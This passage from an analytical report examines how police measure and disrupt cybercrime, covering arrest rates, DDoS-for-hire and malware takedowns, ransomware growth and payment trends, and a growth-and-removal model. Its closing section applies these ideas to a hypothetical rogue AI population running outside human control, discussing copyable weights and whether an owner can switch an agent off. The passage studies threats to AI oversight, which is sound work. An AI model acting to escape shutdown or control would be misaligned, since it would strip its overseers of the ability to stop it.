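The estimate starts with arrests in 2016. State and local police reported 581 for hacking, and the Secret Service reported 251. The FBI had not published a comparable figure for that year, so the estimate assumes it was similar to the 105 arrests in 2014 or the 49 in 2015. The stated total is 871 to 927. The parts add up to 881 to 937, but the difference is too small to matter.

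Dividing the upper total by the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received in 2016 gives 0.31%. If only one victim in six reports the crime, the estimate falls to 0.05%.

The number of complaints is a questionable denominator. Eoyang and colleagues themselves counted at most 193,700 of them as serious attempts at a breach. Using that number instead would raise the rate to nearly 0.5%. The complaints also include many kinds of online fraud, while most of the arrests were for hacking.

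One attack can also produce many reports. *Advancing Accurate and Objective Cybercrime Metrics* (2020) quotes earlier researchers who warned that surveys could count a single virus incident many times if several people in the same organisation reported it. The American Statistical Association's *The Challenges of Measuring Cybercrime in America* asks whether a breach affecting a million customers is one crime or many.

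The estimate also understates the risk to an individual criminal, because one person may commit many crimes. The 148 LockBit affiliates who built attacks averaged about 47 each. If police arrested one of them, Third Way would count one arrest for 47 incidents, although the arrest might solve all 47. The 0.3% therefore isn't directly comparable with the 18% of US property crimes that police cleared in 2016, which is a share of cases solved.

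A newer figure is available for England and Wales, where police brought 61 computer misuse charges in the year to March 2025. The rate depends enormously on what we divide by:

| Denominator | Number | Charges as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Offences referred to local police forces | 2,202 | 2.8% |
| Offences recorded by police | 55,576 | 0.11% |
| Incidents estimated from a household survey | About 692,000 | 0.009% |

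The survey estimate comes from ONS, the British statistics office, and includes incidents that nobody reported. The number of charges may rise because London's Metropolitan Police had trouble submitting its data, and some of the charges relate to offences from earlier years. There is no later figure yet, because the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) leaves out computer misuse while police move to a new reporting system.

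American counts vary widely too. Police recorded 155,698 incidents in cyberspace in 2024, according to the FBI's *Reported Crimes in Cyberspace, NIBRS 2024* (2026), while the FBI's complaint centre received more than a million complaints in 2025. We shouldn't take any single percentage very seriously, but the rate is well under 1% whichever of these counts we divide by, unless we include only cases that officials had already selected as promising.

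### Parts that can be replaced

Authorities can disrupt an operation without stopping it for good, because its operators can easily replace their equipment. LockBit had a new leak site days after Operation Cronos, and Aeza started moving its US IP addresses within 24 hours of being sanctioned.

Criminals can prepare for the seizure of a server by keeping an identical copy in another country. Eurojust and Europol point out that data can move between data centres in seconds, while a formal request for evidence can take months. Some newer systems spread files across many independent machines, so there is no single hosting company that police could ask to remove them.

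Operators still need money, working copies of their software and somebody who knows how to set it up to build a good replacement for seized servers. Seizing servers therefore achieves more when police also take the operators' savings or arrest the administrator, as they did with 911 S5.

### Innocent users of the same networks

Even when police know who is responsible and exactly which machine or address that person is using, they may hesitate to shut it down because other people depend on it. Blocking one of the shared addresses described above could, in the worst case, cut off tens of thousands of other people.

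When police acted against Gootloader, they cleaned the hacked websites. Switching the sites off would have been easier, but it would have punished their owners. Cleaning other people's machines is also risky, because a mistake could damage them.

The same concern supports the carriers' argument for staying neutral about the hosts they connect, but less so when most of a host's customers are criminals. Having fewer subscribers share each address could also avoid some of the harm. Some European countries set a limit of between 16 and 64 subscribers per address, so a block there would affect far fewer innocent people, and investigators would have fewer users to rule out.

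### Which obstacles come from people and which from technology

Some of the reasons don't depend on where the offender lives. If he moved to the victim's home town, he would lose his safe haven, because local police could arrest him without asking a foreign government. But his servers would be just as easy to replace, and they would still share networks with innocent people.

| Reason | Step it mainly blocks | Where it comes from |
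|---|---|---|
| Safe havens and state ties | Attribution to arrest | Offenders' citizenship and diplomacy |
| Proof that a court accepts | Attribution to charges | Courts' standards, made harder to meet by shared addresses and missing records |
| Split between companies and agencies | Detection to disruption | Laws on privacy and hacking |
| Too few investigators | Identification to attribution | Police budgets and hiring |
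| Choosing to keep watching | Identification to disruption | Defenders' judgement |
| Replaceable parts | Disruption to suppression | Technology |
| Innocent users | Attribution to disruption | Shared networks |

The obstacles that depend on governments can disappear quickly. Russia arrested REvil members after sheltering them for years, and Cambodia handed over Chen Zhi about three months after the US indictment became public. These obstacles can also return, since a government that has made one arrest doesn't have to make another. The technical obstacles change more slowly, and no single government can remove them.

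Safe havens and replaceable servers also make each other harder to overcome. When criminals can replace their servers, the best response is often to arrest whoever replaces them, but a safe haven rules that out. Police can then only go after the servers, the part of the operation that criminals can most easily replace. AI agents running outside human control could leave police in the same position even without a safe haven, if there were nobody to arrest.

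## What have takedowns been measured to achieve?

The best measurements of what police achieve by seizing servers and web addresses come from the market for DDoS attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Researchers can count these attacks themselves, whereas for ransomware they mostly have to rely on criminals' claims.

### The takedown of DDoS-for-hire sites

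Websites known as booters sell DDoS attacks for as little as a few dollars a month to people with little technical skill. A typical attack lasts five to ten minutes. Customers have used these attacks to knock opponents out of online games and to disrupt school exams.

Police acted against booters in two waves. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. American authorities arrested six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. On 5 May 2023 police seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in the first wave.

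The British National Crime Agency also tried to frighten customers. It set up fake booters, which warned anyone who registered that DDoS attacks are illegal, and it bought search advertisements with the same message.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Some of the team had helped police monitor and rank the booters beforehand, so they had some reason to hope the operation had worked. Their data were unusually good. The researchers hosted the page that the seized domains sent visitors to, and logged 20.7 million requests there. They estimated earlier traffic with figures from Similarweb, a web analytics company, and collected 1,704 posts from a hacking forum and more than 34,000 Telegram messages.

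#### Most sites returned, but most visitors did not

Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most of those 25 kept their old name and changed only the ending of the address. All 11 booters in the second wave came back, after a median of 42 hours.

Operators also seem to have learned from the first wave. The median time between registering a new domain and having a working site fell from eight hours to two. The share of seized domains registered in the US fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second, although the second figure covers only 13 domains.

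Customers were slower to return. After the first wave, traffic to the replacement domains settled 80–90% below what the seized ones had received. Some customers may not have known where to look, because booters were disappearing from search results and a popular directory of them had closed. About three quarters of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites had tried only one of them.

The second wave cut traffic to the replacement domains by another 70%, but traffic recovered within two weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first wave had left a smaller, more committed group of customers.

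#### Attacks recovered within about six weeks

The researchers used four sets of attack records to check whether attacks had fallen as far as visits and stayed down, which would have made the takedown a great success.

Two of the data sets came from honeypots, which are decoy machines. Many booters send small requests to badly configured machines and forge the return address, so that the machines send much larger replies to the victim. The honeypots, Hopscotch and AmpPot, pose as such machines and record the requests without attacking anyone. The third data set came from customers of NETSCOUT, a network security company, and the fourth from the attack totals that booters publish about themselves.

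Attack numbers also change with the seasons, so the team used negative binomial regression to separate the takedown's effect from the usual trend and time of year. The last column below converts the model's coefficients into percentages. The NETSCOUT row covers only attacks that use UDP, the type of traffic most associated with booters.

| Source | Weekly attacks before the first wave | Weekly attacks after | Fall after allowing for trend and season (95% range) |
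|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% (3–62%) |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% (13–63%) |
| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% (4–26%) |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% (5–20%) |

All four sources show a statistically significant fall, though the ranges are wide. NETSCOUT's figures for attacks over TCP, another type of traffic, show no significant change, which suggests the takedown affected booters in particular. The second wave had no significant effect in any of the sources.

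The fall in attacks lasted six weeks at most. The takedown may not have caused all of it, because the first wave of the takedown came just before Christmas, when attacks often drop anyway. Two of the four sources also show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the measured fall as an upper limit on what the police achieved.

So attacks recovered even though the replacement sites stayed much less busy than the originals. New, smaller booters opened, and two large ones that accounted for more than half of the self-reported attacks survived both waves of takedowns. Some customers may also have switched to other kinds of attack.

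#### Whether customers became more afraid

Vu and colleagues think the campaign also made people see booters as riskier. Five years earlier, forum users had mostly talked about how unskilled British police were. Now more worried about arrest, and far fewer thought booters were legal. Weekly messages in the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 over two months. Two operators openly gave up, advertising their code and domains for sale or looking for freelance work.

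This evidence is weaker than the attack counts because few posts discussed arrest, and the researchers believe the forum's users are no longer a major group of customers. Fear may have affected individual operators, but it doesn't seem to have reduced the number of attacks for long.

Advertising may have worked better. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning British users that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere continued to rise, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. Many booter customers are thought to be teenagers who don't realise they are breaking the law. A warning is much less likely to deter a professional ransomware affiliate in Russia.

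Police have continued the seizures since the second wave. They seized 27 booters in December 2024, and The Hacker News reports another round that took 53 domains. Frequent seizures might keep the market smaller even if the effect of each one fades, especially if police time them for school holidays. But the study's attack records end in June 2023, so we can't use them to test this.

### Malware networks during and after takedowns

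Takedowns have had less consistent effects on networks that spread malware. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) followed three of these networks using download records from 12 million customers of the security company Symantec. The records cover one day a week from October 2015 to September 2016 and contain 81.5 million downloads.

Each record shows which file was downloaded, which server it came from and which program fetched it. The researchers linked these records into chains and tracked how many files, servers and domains each network used. To work out which malware a file belonged to, they used antivirus labels from three to four years later, because antivirus companies can take months or years to recognise a malicious file.

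The first network was Dridex, the malware Evil Corp used to make money. For 60 days in late 2015, police used a sinkhole against it, redirecting messages from infected computers to a server that defenders controlled. Dridex's delivery network grew during those 60 days and didn't start shrinking until March 2016. It added servers in the US and the UK, the two countries leading the operation.

Ife and colleagues suggest that the operators may have been retaliating, or expanding because they expected to lose part of the network. A simpler explanation is that police redirected the servers that controlled infected computers, but not the separate servers that delivered new copies of Dridex.

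In December 2015, police took some of the servers used by Dorkbot, a data-stealing worm. Its network activity fell sharply but briefly, and the takedown had no visible long-term effect. Dorkbot already rotated between servers in different countries and replaced almost all of its files every week, so losing some servers may not have mattered much.

The third network, Upatre, installed other criminals' malware, including Dyre, which stole bank logins. Police arrested Dyre's alleged operators in Moscow in November 2015, and Upatre's activity fell rapidly over the following weeks. In April 2016, Upatre switched from spreading mainly through email services to using a file-sharing site and large numbers of apparently machine-generated Russian domains. The number of internet addresses it used continued to fall.

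The Moscow arrests may therefore have done more lasting damage than either of the other operations, but this is only one case, and the researchers could not explain why arresting Dyre's operators would reduce downloads of Upatre. The study had no comparison group of networks that police left alone and few details of what police had taken down, so we cannot tell how much each takedown contributed to what happened afterward.

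Older research is mixed too. A 2009 study, described by Ife and colleagues, found that spam fell significantly around the time McColo, a hosting company that spammers relied on, went offline in 2008. A 2015 study of spam from internet providers found that most botnet takedowns had little effect after six weeks, though the effects lasted longer when takedowns included seizures.

The effect of an earlier booter takedown, in 2018, also wore off after about six weeks. Criminals may need roughly that long to rebuild or find another supplier. But spam and DDoS attacks are different businesses, so the similar figures could be a coincidence.

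### Where the criminals go

Booter customers could move to another seller when police seized the one they used. A group that closed without any police action shows how easily the more skilled people in ransomware can do the same.

In April 2025 RansomHub, then the most active ransomware group, suddenly went offline. A rival called DragonForce claimed that RansomHub had joined it. Whether or not this was true, RansomHub's affiliates had lost their usual software and payment site. The total number of attacks claimed by ransomware groups fell and, by some counts, recovered within weeks as affiliates moved to other groups.

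The recovery looks more or less complete depending on the starting point. Another group, Cl0p, had inflated the totals for early 2025 by listing hundreds of victims from a single campaign, so the totals would probably have fallen somewhat even if RansomHub had not closed.

Qilin seems to have been one of the main beneficiaries, and its monthly victim listings roughly doubled during 2025. According to *Who Runs the Ransomware Group Qilin?* (Krebs, 2026), affiliates might choose Qilin because it pays them at least 80% of each ransom and, unlike most Russian groups, is willing to work with English speakers. Its leader has also said that Qilin worked with RansomHub, but this doesn't show how many affiliates switched.

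Affiliates may move to other groups more slowly, or in smaller numbers, after a police operation than they did after RansomHub closed. LockBit's affiliates had more reason to be afraid after Operation Cronos than RansomHub's affiliates did, because nobody had announced arrests or published usernames in RansomHub's case. Other groups might also not have trusted LockBit's affiliates.

Cybercriminals still regroup after takedowns often enough for police to plan for it. When Operation Endgame, an international campaign against malware networks, entered a new phase in 2025, its targets included successors to groups that police had hit in 2024, according to Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*. They also included Qakbot, which the FBI had crippled in 2023.

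The largest surviving competitor doesn't always gain the most. Large booters absorbed much of the market after the 2018 booter takedown, but after the first wave of takedowns in 2022 they stayed about the same size and small newcomers made up the difference. Police who watched only the biggest remaining booters then might have concluded that there was hardly any displacement.

### Operations that seem to have ended

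Some operations have not come back. The fraud service 911 S5 appears to be one, but three other cases show how hard it is to be sure.

#### Hive

Hive was a ransomware group that had attacked more than 1,500 victims and collected over $100 million since June 2021, according to the US Justice Department. The FBI got into its network in July 2022 and spent about six months secretly passing decryption keys to victims. More than 300 keys went to organisations under attack at the time, and over 1,000 went to earlier victims.

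US officials said this spared victims $130 million in ransom demands. The actual saving was probably smaller, since many victims would have refused to pay or would have negotiated a lower ransom. But the Hive operation shows that investigators can sometimes help a group's victims while continuing to watch the group. In 2021, the FBI had been slow to help victims with REvil's key.

In January 2023, American, German and Dutch authorities seized Hive's servers and websites. They announced no arrests, but Hive never returned under that name. In October 2023, researchers noticed that a new group, Hunters International, was using much of Hive's code. Hunters International said it had bought the code and was a separate group. In July 2025, it announced that it was closing.

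Hive is only a probable case of suppression. If Hunters International was telling the truth, police ended Hive as an organisation but did not stop others from using its software. If it was lying, Hive came back within nine months.

#### KillSec

Police had a much better chance of ending KillSec because they could reach its suspected operators. The ransomware group appeared in 2024 and carried out about 1,000 attacks, at least half of them successful, according to authorities cited in Reddick (2026), *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader*. It was one of the cheapest ransomware services, and its tools let people with limited skills carry out attacks.

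Several countries began investigating in early 2025. Around 1 October 2026, police seized five servers and the leak site, searched eight homes in Spain, Greece, Romania and the UK, and made three arrests. Spanish police arrested the suspected leader, a 16-year-old Romanian, in Alicante. A suspected developer had turned 18 in August.

*Police Target KillSec Ransomware Group with Arrests and Seizures* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that British police arrested a Dutch man living in the UK and that US prosecutors charged him. Europol said the operation against KillSec kept at least 110 terabytes of stolen data from being published.

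KillSec was still active when police acted against it. RansomLook's *Killsec3*, a page that tracks the group's leak site, recorded 46 posts in one week in late September, which makes it less likely that the group was already declining on its own. However, those posts may have been a batch of older victims.

No public report of a return had appeared by early December, about nine weeks later. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because StealC took up to five months to rebuild and DanaBot took about six.

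The security company Group-IB, which helped with the investigation, says KillSec depended on a small core team that wrote its software and approved every copy. Group-IB's chief executive argues that servers can be replaced within weeks but the people who build the platform cannot. He has an interest in presenting the operation as decisive, and Qilin kept operating after its alleged developer was arrested. But Qilin's other leading members were still free, whereas police appear to have found much of KillSec's core team.

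#### AudiA6

AudiA6 laundered cryptocurrency for ransomware groups and other criminals. Customers sent it stolen coins and got cleaned ones back within about an hour, minus a commission of 3–10%. According to Flare's *The Rise and Fall of AudiA6*, it advertised on Russian-language criminal forums from 2021 to 2026 and promised that the returned coins would pass cryptocurrency exchanges' checks for dirty money.

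The service used thousands of exchange accounts opened with stolen or purchased identities. It laundered more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025, according to Europol's account in FDIC OIG's *Ransomware gangs cut off from EUR 336 million ‘AudiA6’ crypto laundering pipeline* (2026). IRS's *Two charged in connection with cryptocurrency money laundering service* (2026) gives more than $389 million, which is probably the same amount in dollars.

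In September 2025 Polish police arrested a Ukrainian man connected to AudiA6 and found evidence on his devices that led to other suspects. The service kept advertising. On 10 June 2026 authorities arrested its two alleged administrators in Georgia, seized more than 30 servers and took down 25 domains. They also blocked the group's Telegram accounts and seized more than 80 vehicles and several properties.

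Authorities froze or seized only about €778,000 in cryptocurrency. AudiA6 would have earned €10 million to €34 million in commissions on €336 million, so the cryptocurrency was roughly 2–8% of its revenue, not counting the vehicles and property. The administrators may have spent much of the rest, but anyone still free could have access to some of it.

AudiA6 seems not to have been publicly reported as returning in the almost six months since. A relaunch under the same name would be easy to notice because the service depended on advertising, but a quieter successor might not be. Its customers still had money to launder, and nobody has published an estimate of how many found another service or what they now pay. If commissions have risen, the takedown could be reducing criminals' profits even without reducing the number of attacks.

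Police arrested the people they believed ran KillSec and AudiA6 and seized the servers, as they did in the 911 S5 case. The Hive case suggests that arrests are not always necessary.

### How long a typical group lasts

Case histories of famous groups such as LockBit suffer from survivorship bias. A group that attacks a few companies and gives up rarely gets a detailed investigation, so the case histories make criminal groups look tougher than most are.

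The takedown studies have a related problem because police choose which operations to target. They tend to choose large ones, which may be better at recovering, but they also choose ones they can reach, which should be easier to stop, so we can't tell in which direction the results are skewed. Ife and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to botnets that police never targeted.

The best correction would be a list of every group that researchers had identified by a certain date, with how long each one lasted. Quarterly counts of active groups are a rougher substitute. According to Check Point figures reported by Pogorelec, 91 ransomware brands claimed at least one victim in the second quarter of 2026, and 117 did in the third. Of the 117, 51 had claimed no victims in the second quarter, so 66 were active in both. The other 25 of the original 91, or about 27%, claimed none in the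 third.

If brands went silent at that rate every quarter, half would be gone in a little over six months. This is a crude estimate because it rests on one pair of quarters. New groups probably disappear faster than established ones. Orova, for example, appeared in July 2026 and listed 35 victims in August but two in September, while Qilin has lasted four years.

A group that stops claiming victims may not have ended. Of the 51 brands, 42 were new and nine had returned after at least one quarter without a claimed victim. A group that changes its name also counts as one disappearance and one arrival, even if the same people run it.

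The typical named group is therefore probably much less durable than the famous ones. But nobody has shown that being identified ends most of the less famous groups. They may run out of money, fall out with their affiliates or find that too few victims pay.

A group that lasts for years can also attack many more organisations than a short-lived one, so long-lived groups matter disproportionately to victims. Although most brands are short-lived, the market has not emptied. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, 25 brands went silent, while 51 others appeared or came back.

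## Does an operation that is visible and still running stay limited?

Being known can make it harder for a criminal group to operate, even if nobody shuts it down. Ransomware is a good test of this because the groups publish their names and victims, and several companies count the victims. Ransomware groups listed more victims between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter on record, although fewer victims seem willing to pay and the groups' total income has been roughly flat.

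### What being known costs a group

Victims may break the law by paying a group that a government has sanctioned. DLA Piper, a law firm, lists sanctions risk among the main things victims weigh, along with reputation and lost working time. But a group can change its name, as Evil Corp did, and 42 brands claimed their first victims in the third quarter of 2026. Those names were very unlikely to be on sanctions lists yet, though some of the people behind them may have been.

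A well-known group can also lose affiliates, as LockBit did after Operation Cronos, or find it harder to trust new ones. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's threat intelligence team, describes signs that groups now vet affiliates more strictly because of police pressure and general instability. Vetting presumably slows recruitment. But Akira does not advertise publicly for affiliates and was still one of the two most active ransomware services of 2025, so its caution can't have held it back too much.

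Rebuilding after a disruption takes time and money. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, concludes in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* that the disruptions of 2025 raised attackers' costs without drastically reducing attacks. Meanwhile, the average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures Chainalysis quotes from the security company Darkweb IQ. An affiliate who had to start again could therefore buy access for less than a third of the old price.

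Publicly identified leaders risk arrest whenever they travel. The ransomware group Devman may be the best example of that risk ending an operation. Check Point Research reports that Devman's alleged operator was added to Interpol's wanted list in January 2026, and that all three of the group's leak sites were offline by early February. The group listed 82 victims in the last quarter of 2025 and 25 in the first quarter of 2026, 24 of them in January. The timing suggests that he gave up or went into hiding. But he had already worked with two earlier groups, Conti and Black Basta, so he may have moved to another one. LockBit's alleged leader, by contrast, kept operating after governments named him.

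Defenders can also study a group they know about. In May 2026, the administrator of The Gentlemen acknowledged a leak from its internal systems. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026) describes the leaked chats, which showed that the group had a core team of only about nine people, who used AI-assisted tools. The Gentlemen listed 339 victims in the third quarter, about twice as many as in the first, so the exposure does not seem to have limited it much.

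Attackers can change methods that defenders have learned to recognise. Beacon, a well-known program for controlling hacked computers, appeared in about 2% of the ransomware intrusions that Google's Mandiant team investigated in 2025, down from 11% in 2024. Sadayappan and colleagues saw attackers use several other programs for the same job.

Exposure may do more damage by teaching victims not to trust the criminals. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), from Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, says many advisers had recommended paying LockBit because it seemed to have good commercial reasons to delete stolen data. Operation Cronos proved them wrong. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that chats leaked that year from another gang, Silent Ransom Group, identified several victims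 who had paid to keep their incidents secret. A company that reads about either case has less reason to pay any group, including one that nobody has infiltrated.

### Whether ransomware has grown

Check Point's quarterly figures add up to about 7,900 listed victims in 2025. Groups listed another 7,091 in the first nine months of 2026, 29% more than in the same months of 2025.

Other companies' counts are similar. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the research company Comparitech found 2,627 claimed attacks in the third quarter, also a record. Check Point counted 2,830. For August, the security company NCC counted 1,073 victims, according to *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026* (Palmer, 2026), and Check Point counted 1,042. These counts all rely largely on the criminals' own claims, so their agreement is only limited evidence that they are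 accurate.

The number of active groups has risen less steadily. Check Point Research counted 51 in the first quarter of 2024, 85 in the third quarter of 2025, 71 at the start of 2026 and 117 in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the new groups are probably old ones under new names.

The number of victims listed on leak sites can rise without any increase in attacks. The sites mostly omit victims who pay, so the lists can also grow when fewer victims pay, as Sadayappan and colleagues point out. Suppose criminals attack 100 companies one year and half pay, leaving 50 to appear on leak sites. If they attack 100 the next year and only a quarter pay, 75 appear, an increase of 50%.

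This probably explains some of the recent growth, but it can't explain all of it. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025* reports that 23% of victims in Coveware's cases paid that quarter. If those cases were typical, about 77% of victims could have ended up on leak sites. Even if nobody had paid a year later, listings would have risen by only 30%, but Check Point's count rose by 78%. The rest of the increase must come from more attacks or from more false, old or previously unlisted claims.

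### Whether ransomware still pays

Chainalysis estimates that ransomware groups received $820 million in 2025, 8% less than the $892 million they received in 2024. But the fall may not be real, because the company raises its estimates as it finds older payments. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, slightly below its first estimate for 2025, and it expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million.

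Ransomware groups earned at least a third less per claimed victim in 2025, because the number of claimed victims rose by about 50% while total payments hardly changed. This fits the view of Sadayappan and colleagues that ransomware is becoming less profitable, though groups that exaggerate their victim lists also lower this average.

The sources disagree most about how many victims pay. Chainalysis puts the share at 28% in 2025, possibly the lowest ever. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's earlier figures as 78.9% for 2022, 72.2% for 2023 and 63.8% for 2024. The drop from 2024 to 2025 is hard to take literally. If the share of victims who refused had doubled from 36% to 72%, listings should have doubled too, even with no extra attacks, but they rose by only half. Either attacks fell in 2025, or the payment figures for the two years are not really comparable.

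S-RM, a security consultancy whose figures DLA Piper summarises, found that ransom payment became more common in 2025. Sophos (2026) found that 48% of victims whose data had been encrypted paid the ransom, close to its average for the past four years.

Sophos, Coveware and S-RM study different victims. Sophos surveys organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, and its 48% figure excludes attacks that involved only data theft. Companies with locked files have a stronger reason to pay than those threatened only with publication. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of the data-theft victims in Coveware's cases paid. Coveware and S-RM each report on their own cases, so a change in who hires them could also change their results.

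| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed victims (Check Point) | 977 in the first quarter | About 7,900 | 7,091 in nine months |
| Active groups (Check Point) | 51 in the first quarter | 85 in the third quarter | 117 in the third quarter |
| Total payments (Chainalysis) | $892 million | $820 million, likely to be revised upwards | No figure yet |
| Share who paid (Chainalysis) | 63.8% | 28% | No figure yet |
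| Share who paid (Coveware) | Not given | 23% in the third quarter | Record low in the second quarter, slightly higher in the third |
| Share who paid (S-RM) | 14% | 24% | No figure yet |
| Share who paid, encrypted data only (Sophos, by year of report) | Not given | Not given | 48% |
| Median payment (Chainalysis) | $12,738 | $59,556 | No figure yet |
| Median payment (Coveware) | Not given | $140,000 in the third quarter | $400,000 in the third quarter |
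| Median payment (Sophos, by year of report) | Not given | $1 million | $769,000 |

The median is the middle payment when all payments are ordered by size. It can rise because criminals demand more, but also because victims who would have paid small ransoms stop paying, so it can rise while total income stays flat. It can also change sharply between quarters. In Coveware's cases, the median rose by 167% between the second and third quarters of 2026 while the average fell by 45%.

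Better preparation probably explains much of the reluctance to pay. Sadayappan and colleagues cite research by the security team Unit 42, which found that nearly half of ransomware victims could restore their files from backups in 2024, compared with 11% in 2022. Backups work equally well whether or not the attackers are well known.

### A simple model of growth and removal

An operation may stay at the same size because defenders keep removing parts of it, or because it has run out of room to grow. A standard equation from population biology helps to separate the two:

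dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K) − rN

Here N is the size of the population, such as the number of active attackers, and dN/dt is how fast it changes. The ceiling K is the largest population that the available victims, money and skilled people can support, and g is the growth rate when N is far below K. Defenders remove members at rate r.

When the population is small, N/K is close to zero and it grows at nearly the full rate g. As N approaches K, growth slows towards zero. The population stops changing when growth equals removal, which happens when g(1 − N/K) = r. Rearranging gives the stable size:

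N = K(1 − r/g)

If the removal rate r is at least as large as the growth rate g, the population dies out. Otherwise it settles below the ceiling. For example, if defenders remove members at half the growth rate, the population settles at half its ceiling.

Exposure affects different parts of this equation. Sanctions and evidence of broken promises lower K by reducing the money available. Careful vetting and constant rebuilding lower g, while arrests and affiliates leaving out of fear raise r. Lowering g without removing anyone only delays growth, because the population still eventually reaches K.

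Three populations with very different ceilings can all settle at 500 members. All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Ceiling | Removal rate as a share of growth rate | Stable size | Size if defenders stop | Size if the growth rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 1,000 | 750 |
| 5,000 | 90% | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

Someone who counted 500 attackers every year could not tell which row applied. If the ceiling is 500, defenders are achieving nothing, even though the population looks contained. If the ceiling is 5,000, they are doing extremely well, but if better criminal tools doubled the growth rate, the population would grow more than fivefold even with defenders just as active as before.

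The model leaves out a lot. It treats all attackers as equal, although Qilin alone listed 13% of victims in the third quarter of 2026. It also keeps the ceiling fixed, even though the number of vulnerable companies changes constantly.

### When takedowns are rare

Police usually remove criminals in occasional large operations, and may leave the same market alone for months or years afterward.

Suppose a population is far below its ceiling and doubles every T years, and that police carry out a takedown every P years. Between takedowns it multiplies by 2^(P/T). To bring it back to where it started, each takedown must remove this share of it:

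1 − 2^(−P/T)

Suppose a population of 100 attackers doubles every six months and police carry out a takedown every two years. After two years there are 1,600 attackers. Police must then remove 1,500 of them, or 93.75%, just to keep the population from growing from one takedown to the next.

If they remove less, the population grows from one takedown to the next until the ceiling slows it down. With the same illustrative numbers, police who removed half the population every two years would eventually find it back at 93% of its ceiling each time they returned. If they removed 90% each time, it would recover to only 40%.

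If police act more often, each takedown can remove less. Removing half of this population every six months would be enough to hold it level. Slower growth also reduces the share that a takedown must remove. If ransomware attacks grew by 50% a year, roughly the rate at which listed victims rose in 2025, they would multiply by 2.25 in two years, and a takedown would then need to remove about 56%. But the 2025 growth happened despite police action, so growth would probably have been faster without it.

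Actual takedowns have achieved much less than 93.75%. The first wave against DDoS-for-hire sites, in December 2022, cut attacks by roughly 40% at most, and attacks recovered within six weeks. If police could repeat that result every six weeks, attacks might stay about a fifth below their usual level on average. That estimate is optimistic, because the second wave had no measurable effect on attacks.

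### What seems to limit ransomware

The number of listed ransomware victims held steady through the first half of 2026, then rose by about a third in the third quarter. Check Point Research counted 2,122 victims in the first quarter and wrote in May that the long growth trend was stabilising. The second-quarter count was 2,139. Whatever kept the count level for those six months was not a limit that defenders could rely on.

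The groups' income has stayed within a narrower range, between $800 million and $900 million in both 2024 and 2025. Under the model, police may have removed enough attackers to hold income down, or victims may have lowered the ceiling by refusing to pay. Refusal seems more likely to be the main reason, because the number of active groups rose and victims' backups improved. Police still deserve some credit, since the records they took from LockBit gave victims a good reason to refuse.

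Criminals can still do great harm when their income is limited. The 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), according to Chainalysis. That is three times its estimate of all ransoms paid worldwide that year. Groups that earn less from each victim may also attack more victims to compensate. Sadayappan and colleagues think this may be happening already, as attackers move towards smaller organisations with weaker security.

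Pressure on a known group can keep that group small, as LockBit's weak period suggests, while ransomware as a whole keeps growing. The totals show no sign that publicity has limited the number of victims, but they don't show how many there would have been if police and researchers had left the groups alone, which could be far more than 2,830 a quarter.

To find out, we would need to compare two similar markets where defenders were working against only one. Researchers came close with the British advertising campaign against DDoS attacks, because they could compare the UK with other countries. They can't do this for ransomware, because the same groups attack companies in many countries at once.

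## How would a rogue AI population differ from a criminal group as a target?

A rogue AI population would need computers, just as ransomware groups do, but police couldn't arrest the agents. How hard the agents would be to stop depends mainly on where they run. An agent on a company's own machines has an owner who can switch it off, but an agent running its own copy of a model may not. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 all involved agents with an owner, so they show how long it can take to stop an agent after detecting it when conditions for doing so are unusually good.

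### Where an AI agent runs

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called its weights. To run the model, a computer loads the weights and does arithmetic with them for every piece of text the model reads or writes. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by running commands or opening web pages.

Anyone who has the file of a model's weights can copy it. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a small model, with 1 billion weights in a 768-megabyte file, on a cheap computer at home. At the same compression, a model with 26 billion weights would be about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The leading companies' best models are probably much larger.

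Many agents run on their developer's own computers, especially during training and testing. The developer has the weights and can end the run at any time.

Other agents call a company's model over the internet. The agent's software can be on anybody's computer, but the company runs the model and returns the answer to each request. If the company identifies the agent's account and closes it, the agent stops working until it gets another account or switches to another company's model. The scam market Xinbi depended on Telegram in a similar way.

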